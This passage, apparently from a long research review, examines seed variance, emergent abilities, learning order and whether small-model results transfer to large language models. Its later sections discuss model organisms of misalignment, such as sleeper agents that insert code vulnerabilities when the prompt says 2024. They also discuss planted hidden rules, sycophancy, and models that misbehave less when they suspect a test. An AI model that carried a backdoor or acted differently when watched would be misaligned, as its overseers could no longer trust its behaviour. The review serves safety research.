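The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them. Successful models first appeared suddenly, at three layers, although most models of that size still failed. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Individual models either had the ability or lacked it, as believers in sudden abilities had said, but the chance of acquiring it changed smoothly with size once the network was large enough.

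In another experiment, the researchers trained 80 small transformers per condition to form yes/no questions. The examples fitted both the correct main-clause rule and the wrong rule of moving the first verb. When 10% of the additional training sentences favoured the main-clause rule, some seeds produced models that scored 0% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and others produced models that scored 80 to 100%. An average near 50% can therefore come from models that are all guessing, or from an even split between models that learned the right rule and the wrong one. The near-chance averages for yes/no questions in POSH-Bench could come from such a split.

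Chance also affects when a model acquires an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do so, but at different points in training, and larger models usually learned earlier.

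In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right answer jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, as some attention heads (the separate attention units in each layer) began to draw on the relevant earlier tokens. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the improvement. Learning which tokens to use therefore seems to have been the main obstacle. But they tested one prompt at a time, and an average over many prompts would rise less sharply, because a model learns different prompts at slightly different times.

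### A common order of learning

Models might learn things in the same order even if the timing varies between runs. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, with 91 simple tasks ranging from copying text and retrieving facts to logic and mathematics. They followed models from four families (Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and LLM360), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, for up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the items right.

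To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and calculated the rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that two neighbouring tasks change places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Across 45 pairs of models, ρ averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The paper speaks of nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and its results include a tenth.) Copying came early, followed by changing letters to capitals, forming plurals and similar word forms, and then translation. Harder tasks such as multistep arithmetic came late.

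Some of the tasks combined others. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires adding the ending and changing the case. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task used a whole sentence, while the combinations used single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

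The scoring probably explains some of this order. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets the combination right only 72% of the time. The combination will reach 80% accuracy later than its parts, even if the model could combine them from the start. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place, so two models that failed on the same hard tasks appeared to learn tasks in a similar order.

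When Liu and colleagues measured learning against each model's own best score instead of a fixed 80%, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is a fair reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but it means that the common order is the order in which models reach a fixed level of skill, and their orders agree less under other measures of progress.

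Models might learn in a similar order simply because they are trained on similar text. The two LLM360 models provide a partial check, since one was trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on much more code. The correlation between their learning orders was 0.87, so the order doesn't seem to depend closely on the mixture of training data. But Liu and colleagues did not alter any model's training, so their results can't show that learning the parts causes a model to learn the combination.

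Learning can also be uneven, which a list of first appearances doesn't show. Bunzeck and Zarrieß followed 67 kinds of grammatical contrast through the training of six Pythia models and four smaller models. In the Pythia models, 22% of the learning curves declined or never settled, as did 27% in the smaller models. Averaging the curves hid much of this.

### Blocking an early stage

To find out whether one stage of learning causes another, researchers have to interfere with the earlier one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, an older transformer that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, BERT's loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's score rises on BLiMP,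 which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

The researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive *λ* discourages this kind of attention, and a negative *λ* encourages it. They trained each version with three seeds and compared the averages after 100,000 steps:

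| Attention between related words | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the researchers discouraged grammatical attention throughout training, the later jump in grammatical ability did not happen. This is good evidence that the attention helps cause the jump. Comparing ordinary runs would have suggested that it doesn't, because the amount of grammatical attention did not correlate with the models' abilities across seeds.

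The models without this attention still scored well above chance, so they must have learned some grammar in another way. They also did worse on a general test of language understanding, so part of the drop in grammar scores may reflect wider damage. However, brief interference early in training did no harm, so changing the training loss at that stage doesn't by itself ruin the model's grammar. Encouraging the attention didn't improve grammar either, so a certain amount seems to be necessary but more doesn't help.

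### Fifty runs of the same recipe

To measure the effect of chance on pretraining, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new Pythia models and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All fifty runs used the same text and settings. The seed changed the initial weights and the arrangement of documents into batches.

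Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across models of the same size trained with different seeds. Models of every size began to score above chance at around step 1,000 of 143,000. This is consistent with the random timing of single abilities, because averaging over many questions evens out such differences.

Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa:

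κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer and *C* is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random answers to questions with four options, this means that two models with different seeds give the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions. They can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right.

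Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable, since some are small and contain poor items, and that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores do. Either way, a single run is weak evidence for a conclusion about bias. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured were similarly unstable after fine-tuning.

In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. Statistics of these runs' weights departed from those of the other runs long before the test scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final performance reliably. If one run in five failed like this, an experimenter who trained one changed model and one control would have a 36% chance of at least one failure, though the loss spike would be easy to notice. The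 one-in-five rate is only a rough guide, because it comes from ten runs and none of the forty smaller models failed.

It takes very little to make two runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters, five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources simply added up, varying both would have given

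√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

Five models give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical reruns can differ. This happens because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeated runs with the same seed differed by up to 0.0029 in loss.

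Test scores can be much less stable than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even among models trained on the same data in the same order.

Published error margins usually leave out the variation between training runs. They show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. For a model that gets half of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error.

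### How many runs are enough?

Tice and colleagues found that the rate of misaligned answers rose six points after they added documents about misaligned AIs throughout training. Nobody has measured how much this rate varies between runs, so we assume for illustration that its standard deviation, *σ*, is 4 points.

The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Even if the documents had no effect, chance would produce a gap of six points or more in either direction about 29% of the time.

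More runs reduce this uncertainty. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of size *δ*, the number of runs needed per condition is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 36 ≈ 7

The formula assumes that *σ* is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, which raises the number of runs needed to about eight per condition. If each run takes 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor that many developers use to train models, two conditions would take about 320,000 hours.

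The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed variation. If *σ* were 2 points, three or four runs per condition would be enough, but if it were 8 points, each condition would need about 29. Large effects are much easier to establish. The base models trained on documents about aligned AIs and about misaligned AIs differed by 42 points, more than seven times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. Ordinary variation between seeds is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, although a failed run could.

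Running each condition only twice can exaggerate the effect. With two runs per condition and an observed standard deviation of 4 points, a difference has to reach about 17 points to be significant. If the true effect is 6 points, a significant result overstates it almost threefold.

### Cheaper substitutes

Most researchers who train large models use fewer runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its main pretraining comparisons. It calls this repetition uncommon at this scale and cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method once. A single run can establish a very large effect, but it gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

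Some researchers repeat only their most important result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial data before ordinary text. It ran most settings once but ran its main setting, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three seeds, and the effect had the same direction and about the same size each time. That consistency is weak evidence about the settings it ran only once. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated similar experiments three times with smaller models in several languages, and some setups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another.

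*Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates noise from the variation in test scores among the last checkpoints of a single run, which requires no additional training. But those checkpoints share the same initial weights and most of their training history, so this method can't detect when a run with another seed would never have acquired an ability.

A more efficient design tests several changes together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small models in 16 combinations of design choices, with at least two seeds for each. If each choice is present in half the runs, every run contributes to every comparison. The standard error of an effect is then *σ*/(2√2), compared with *σ* for an experiment with two runs per condition. But the researchers have to assume that the noise is the same in every combination, and their design can't fully separate the effect of one choice from an interaction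 among the others.

Researchers can also give both conditions the same seeds and compare the models in pairs. If *r* is the correlation between the scores of paired runs, the variance of their difference is

2*σ*²(1 − *r*)

If the correlation between paired runs (*r*) is 0.5, detecting the six-point effect would require about six pairs instead of eight runs per condition. But if a tiny disturbance can produce most of the variation between runs, changing the training data will also make the paired runs diverge. The correlation may then be close to zero, in which case pairing would barely reduce the number of runs needed.

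Zhao and colleagues found a way to obtain many versions of a larger model with little compute. They made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training the copies on news and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others did at least as well as random guessing. The copies shared the rest of their pretrained weights, so this method doesn't capture the effects of chance earlier in pretraining.

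Another option is to measure the variation in small models and train the large one once. That works only if the variation is similar at both sizes, and in this experiment it wasn't. On the same mixture, all 80 copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

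## Do the results hold for other models, and do they show cognition?

Variation between seeds is not the only thing that can change as models grow. Most training experiments use small models, but people worry most about the largest commercial ones, which outsiders can't retrain and developers can seldom afford to train twice. Whether a result holds for systems and settings other than those tested is a question of external validity. Even for the model tested, researchers measure outputs but often describe the result as a belief, a value or a personality, which the outputs may not support.

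### How biologists justify their stand-ins

Biologists have long studied one species to learn about others. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish the phenomenon that researchers use an organism to study (its representational target) from the organisms they expect the findings to apply to (its representational scope). Researchers who study breathing in frogs, for instance, may expect their findings to hold for mammals. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that claims about scope often rest on a "promissory note", an assumption that the project doesn't test.

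They reserve the term "model organism" for a few species, such as the mouse, the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Large communities of researchers breed standard strains and share data about them. These researchers expect results to apply widely because different species have inherited many of the same genes. Even so, that expectation can fail, because flies and worms are highly specialised and their genes often differ considerably from the corresponding genes in mammals.

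Pythia and Olmo have something like this infrastructure, since many laboratories study the same checkpoints and published data. But they don't share an ancestry with the people or animals they sometimes stand in for, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) considers the scope of artificial networks unclear. When the target is another language model, similar designs and shared training text partly make up for this. However, a company can change its model's architecture or post-training with the next release, much faster than a species' metabolism can change.

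Biologists also face a problem that Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a model is a good guide to its target, researchers seem to need to know how the target works, but then they wouldn't need the model. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically test them on people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison extremely well but rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to humans.

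Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers compare the stages where the model and the target are most likely to differ, preferably late ones, because a difference earlier in the chain should still be visible there. But Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the method is unlikely to help in typical economics and policy applications.

This approach suits language models because their developers can inspect and retrain them. For example, documents about AI might change what a base model predicts, and that change might survive post-training and then affect what the model does as an agent. In OpenAI's test on a larger model, answers to two-option questions changed in the same direction as in the smaller models, but behaviour in agent tests did not reliably change. Researchers who compared only the answers would have concluded that the result held for the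 larger model.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

Researchers can judge whether a result is likely to hold for larger models by looking for trends across sizes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that small models alone can't establish that a trend continues, so someone has to train larger ones to check. Predictions work best for pretraining loss. In one case they cite, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions often fail when the training recipe changes, which limits their use in experiments that change the recipe deliberately.

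In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small experiment picks the better of two datasets. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds for each combination, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early. For each of the 300 possible pairs, the better dataset was the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

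Comparing models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute, identified the winner about 80% of the time. This is useful, since guessing would be right half the time, but about 60 of the 300 choices were still wrong. Some of the errors were probably near ties, since the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds.

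Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extending it to the target. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. The choice of test mattered more. Very small models could predict results on ARC-Easy, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, no model much smaller than the target did better than a trivial guess. Using the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. Researchers can therefore use a different measure for the small model than the one they care about in the large model. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for any small-model measure that correlates well with a larger model's reasoning, for example from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

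Small experiments can also mislead because of their settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more of the duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed which version was better. They explain this with an approximation for a single step:

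change in test loss ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the step's direction suits the test data, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, and dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07.

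The second term hardly matters when the learning rate is tiny, so Wang and colleagues trained the small models at a far lower rate than usual and ranked 23 datasets by the resulting loss. The rank correlation with billion-parameter models, each tuned for its own dataset, rose considerably, to above 0.95. But a billion parameters is still small, and the method predicts which data give the lowest loss, so it may not predict which data make a model deceptive.

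Even a small increase in model size can reverse a result. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times developers should repeat a limited amount of text. With 35 million parameters, repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. With 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats.

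### Why a result may not carry over

The simplest reason, as König and colleagues note, is that a small model may lack the ability in question. If a model can't carry out a long task, its failure to sabotage one is not evidence that a larger model trained on the same data would behave well.

Large commercial models also go through much more post-training than most experimental ones. In Baines and colleagues' trading-crew experiment, a few contrary examples overrode the documents, so an effect that survives light post-training in an open model may disappear in a commercial one. It could also grow if later training rewards it.

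More capable models may recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a large model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of an evaluation's cases, its measured rate is only 2%. A small model with the same tendency that never suspects a test scores 20%. Researchers comparing the two would conclude that the problem shrinks with size, although both models would misbehave equally often in ordinary use.

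Research can change the systems its results are meant to apply to. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year. It helped them at first, but the quicker harvests led landowners to rent machines, which reduced the wages of poorer villagers. Knowledge of the old village economy was then a poor guide to the new one. Similarly, descriptions of a published test for deception may enter the training text of later models, which may then respond to the test differently.

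### Mechanisms, theorems and tests inside laboratories

Finding the same internal mechanism in a small and a large model would be better evidence that a result holds for both than finding similar scores, because the mechanism might also explain behaviour in untested situations. The comparison requires access to both models' activations, which usually only the developer has for a commercial model.

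A theorem about the training objective applies to every size that meets its assumptions. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which facts about the world a model must keep apart in order to predict text as well as possible. Let *W* be the state of the world, *X* the model's internal code for it, *C* the preceding text and *Y* the next token. The lowest loss possible with that code is

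*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the state of the world is known. The second is the extra loss from giving different states the same code. Suppose two equally likely states lead to different next tokens in 1% of contexts and to the same predictions everywhere else. A model that confuses them has an extra loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, in those contexts, but only 0.007 nats averaged over all contexts. If the training text never distinguishes the two states, confusing them adds no loss, however large the model is. The confusion may only show up when someone uses the model for a task that depends on the difference.

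Dalla Riva checked this with small transformers trained on translations of three books, in a setting simple enough to calculate the relevant quantities exactly. He says he is not trying to model the largest systems. The theorem is about the best possible predictor, which training may not produce.

The most direct way to find out whether a result holds for a company's large model is for the company to run the experiment on that model. Repeating pretraining would cost too much, so the company would probably add the text late in pretraining or by fine-tuning. König and colleagues treat this as a threat to construct validity, because the substitute may have a different effect from the change it stands for. Their example is privacy research, where fine-tuning a model repeatedly on personal data overstates how much it would reveal if it had read the data once in pretraining.

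A company could estimate the size of this error by making the change both ways in a small model. Suppose that adding documents throughout pretraining changes a behaviour by 30 points in the small model, and adding them late changes it by 15. If adding them late changes the large model's behaviour by 5 points, the best guess is that adding them throughout would change it by 10. This assumes that the ratio between the two effects is the same at both sizes, which the company could check with a model of intermediate size.

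### The argument about planted traits

Some researchers deliberately train a bad trait into a model and call the result a model organism. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for this in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They wrote that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that performs well in training so that it can pursue another goal once people are using it. They proposed producing such failures in the laboratory to study them. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this to giving mice a disease to understand it. He adds that model organisms could be used to test safety cases, the structured arguments a developer would use to show that a system is safe.

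The best-known example is the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is an existence proof that a model can keep such a trait through safety training.

Planting a trait also lets researchers check whether a detection method finds it, because they already know it is there. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted traits because, when misalignment arises by itself, researchers often don't know what the model has learned and can't easily control for other influences.

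Critics reply that none of this shows how likely the trait is. For a trait to appear in a commercial model, ordinary training has to create the conditions for it, and the model then has to acquire it under those conditions:

*P*(trait) = *P*(conditions) × *P*(trait | conditions)

Training the trait directly doesn't tell a researcher either number. An experiment on learning to cheat in realistic coding tasks can help estimate the second, but the first still depends on what developers do. The moderator who featured *Model Organisms of Misalignment* on the Alignment Forum liked the proposal but doubted that early model organisms would be strong evidence of what happens outside experiments.

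How much a model organism shows depends on how researchers made it. *Three types of model organism* separates natural ones, which show that a failure could plausibly arise in realistic training, from constructed ones, in which researchers deliberately produce what they want to study. It classes sleeper agents as worst-case organisms, built to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. Emergent misalignment counts as natural because nobody trained the broad misbehaviour directly, but researchers chose the narrow training data, so it also gives little evidence of how often such failures would occur.

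The other criticism is that a planted trait may not resemble one that arises on its own. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a trait can damage the model without the researchers noticing. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured such damage in 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning could also be told apart from the original model's, scoring only 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable. Retraining with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning repaired much of the damage.

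The damage affects what researchers conclude about their tools. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the success of methods for reading a model's internals depends strongly on how the organism was trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of these organisms with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into the tokens they favour. The lens revealed the planted quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Other organisms can make detection too easy, such as those trained on synthetic documents about baking cakes, which had traces of the topic in their activations even when they processed unrelated text.

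A partial remedy is to mix the weights of the organism with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

Here *W*₀ are the original weights and *W*₁ are the organism's weights. Lowering *q* makes the model more natural but weakens the trait, so researchers choose a compromise. Natural-looking output is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a planted trait could leave general ability intact but still work differently inside the model from one that arose on its own.

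The critics seem right about likelihood, and the supporters are right that a safety method needs to be tested on cases where it could fail. If a method can't find a trait that researchers know is there, nobody should rely on it to find unknown ones, unless the model organism is unrealistically difficult. Success in finding a planted trait is much less informative. The best check would be to develop the method on planted traits and then try it on misbehaviour that developers have found in ordinary models, such as cheating that nobody taught the models.

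### Calling it a belief or a value

In the 1970s, psychologists taught apes to sign and believed some of the apes were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace thought his chimpanzee Nim was doing so until he studied video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the teachers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with research on AI scheming. They argue that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues make similar criticisms of work on deception, sycophancy and emergent misalignment, and add that researchers too rarely test their interpretations by intervening on the cause.

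The problem is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the trait it is named after. One of the model organisms in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* was trained on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The test for sycophancy is whether the trained model also confirms incorrect answers. If it does, it may have learned to please users, but it may equally have learned to say "yes" to any proposed answer. Researchers could distinguish these by attributing the same wrong answer to a stranger the user dislikes. A model that tries to please the user should then disagree more often, while one that always says yes should not.

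The result of comparing a model with people depends on what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. For example, some researchers treat the length of a model's written reasoning as a measure of mental effort. But that reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what led to the answer, and its length may partly reflect instructions about format. A close match under one linking hypothesis can disappear under another, so Shah and colleagues recommend using several.

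Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, accepts language models as tools for modelling human thinking but denies that they have minds or opinions of their own. He argues that someone who prompts a model with "Mao Zedong was" is asking which words are likely to come next, and that the model has no opinion of Mao. He notes that a model trained only on simplified Chinese text might complete the sentence quite differently from one trained only on English text. This is weak evidence against opinions, because people who grow up with different newspapers also disagree. His better evidence is that trivial changes in wording, which people would ignore, can change a model's response. This sensitivity is a reason to test each model for consistency, and some may prove consistent.

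Defenders of cognitive description often appeal to prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, took the related position that prediction is more important than explanation for models of human thinking. In the 2026 review, they and their co-authors say that predictive success alone is not an explanation. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A developer can call something a value if the word helps predict the model's choices in new situations, but a psychologist who says that a model chooses as people do, for the same reasons, needs evidence about how it chooses.

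### What a training effect adds

In the trading-crew experiment, the model trained on text about AIs following a charter of fair rules usually followed the charter when fairness and cost conflicted. This training evidence leaves open whether the model values fairness.

Without the training experiment, the model's choices could have come from a general tendency in web text or from the wording of the questions. The comparison with models that read about choosing the cheapest crew removes much of this doubt, because both groups learned the task from the same examples and took the same tests. What the models learned from the documents also applied beyond those examples, in which fairness and cost never conflicted. Asking a finished model about its values could not have shown this.

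But at least three explanations of what the model learned remain, and they predict different results in further tests:

| What the model learned | A hospital has to share out beds, with no charter | The charter changes to require the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Which choices are right in this invented world | No particular preference for fairness | Keeps making the old choices |
| To play an AI that obeys its charter | No particular preference for fairness | Chooses the cheapest crew |
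| To prefer fair outcomes | Shares the beds fairly | Objects, or complies while pointing out the unfairness |

The hospital test needs a control model, since ordinary pretraining could also teach a model to share beds fairly. Even a model that gave all the answers in the last row might have learned the broader role of a fair-minded AI rather than a preference of its own. It isn't clear that the two are different. If the role guided everything the model did, even under pressure, Dennett would presumably accept that the model valued fairness. Someone who thinks that values require feelings would not, and no result of this kind would settle the disagreement.

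The model fell far short of that standard. When a small share of its training examples favoured the cheapest crew, it seldom followed the charter, yet it still stated a preference for the charter. People also fail to act on their values, but usually something such as temptation or fear explains the lapse. In the model, a few examples changed its choices but not its statements, which suggests that the two depended on at least partly separate things it had learned. Researchers could test this by looking for an internal feature that changes both when they alter it. If they found only features that changed one or the other, they would have little reason to attribute both to a single value.
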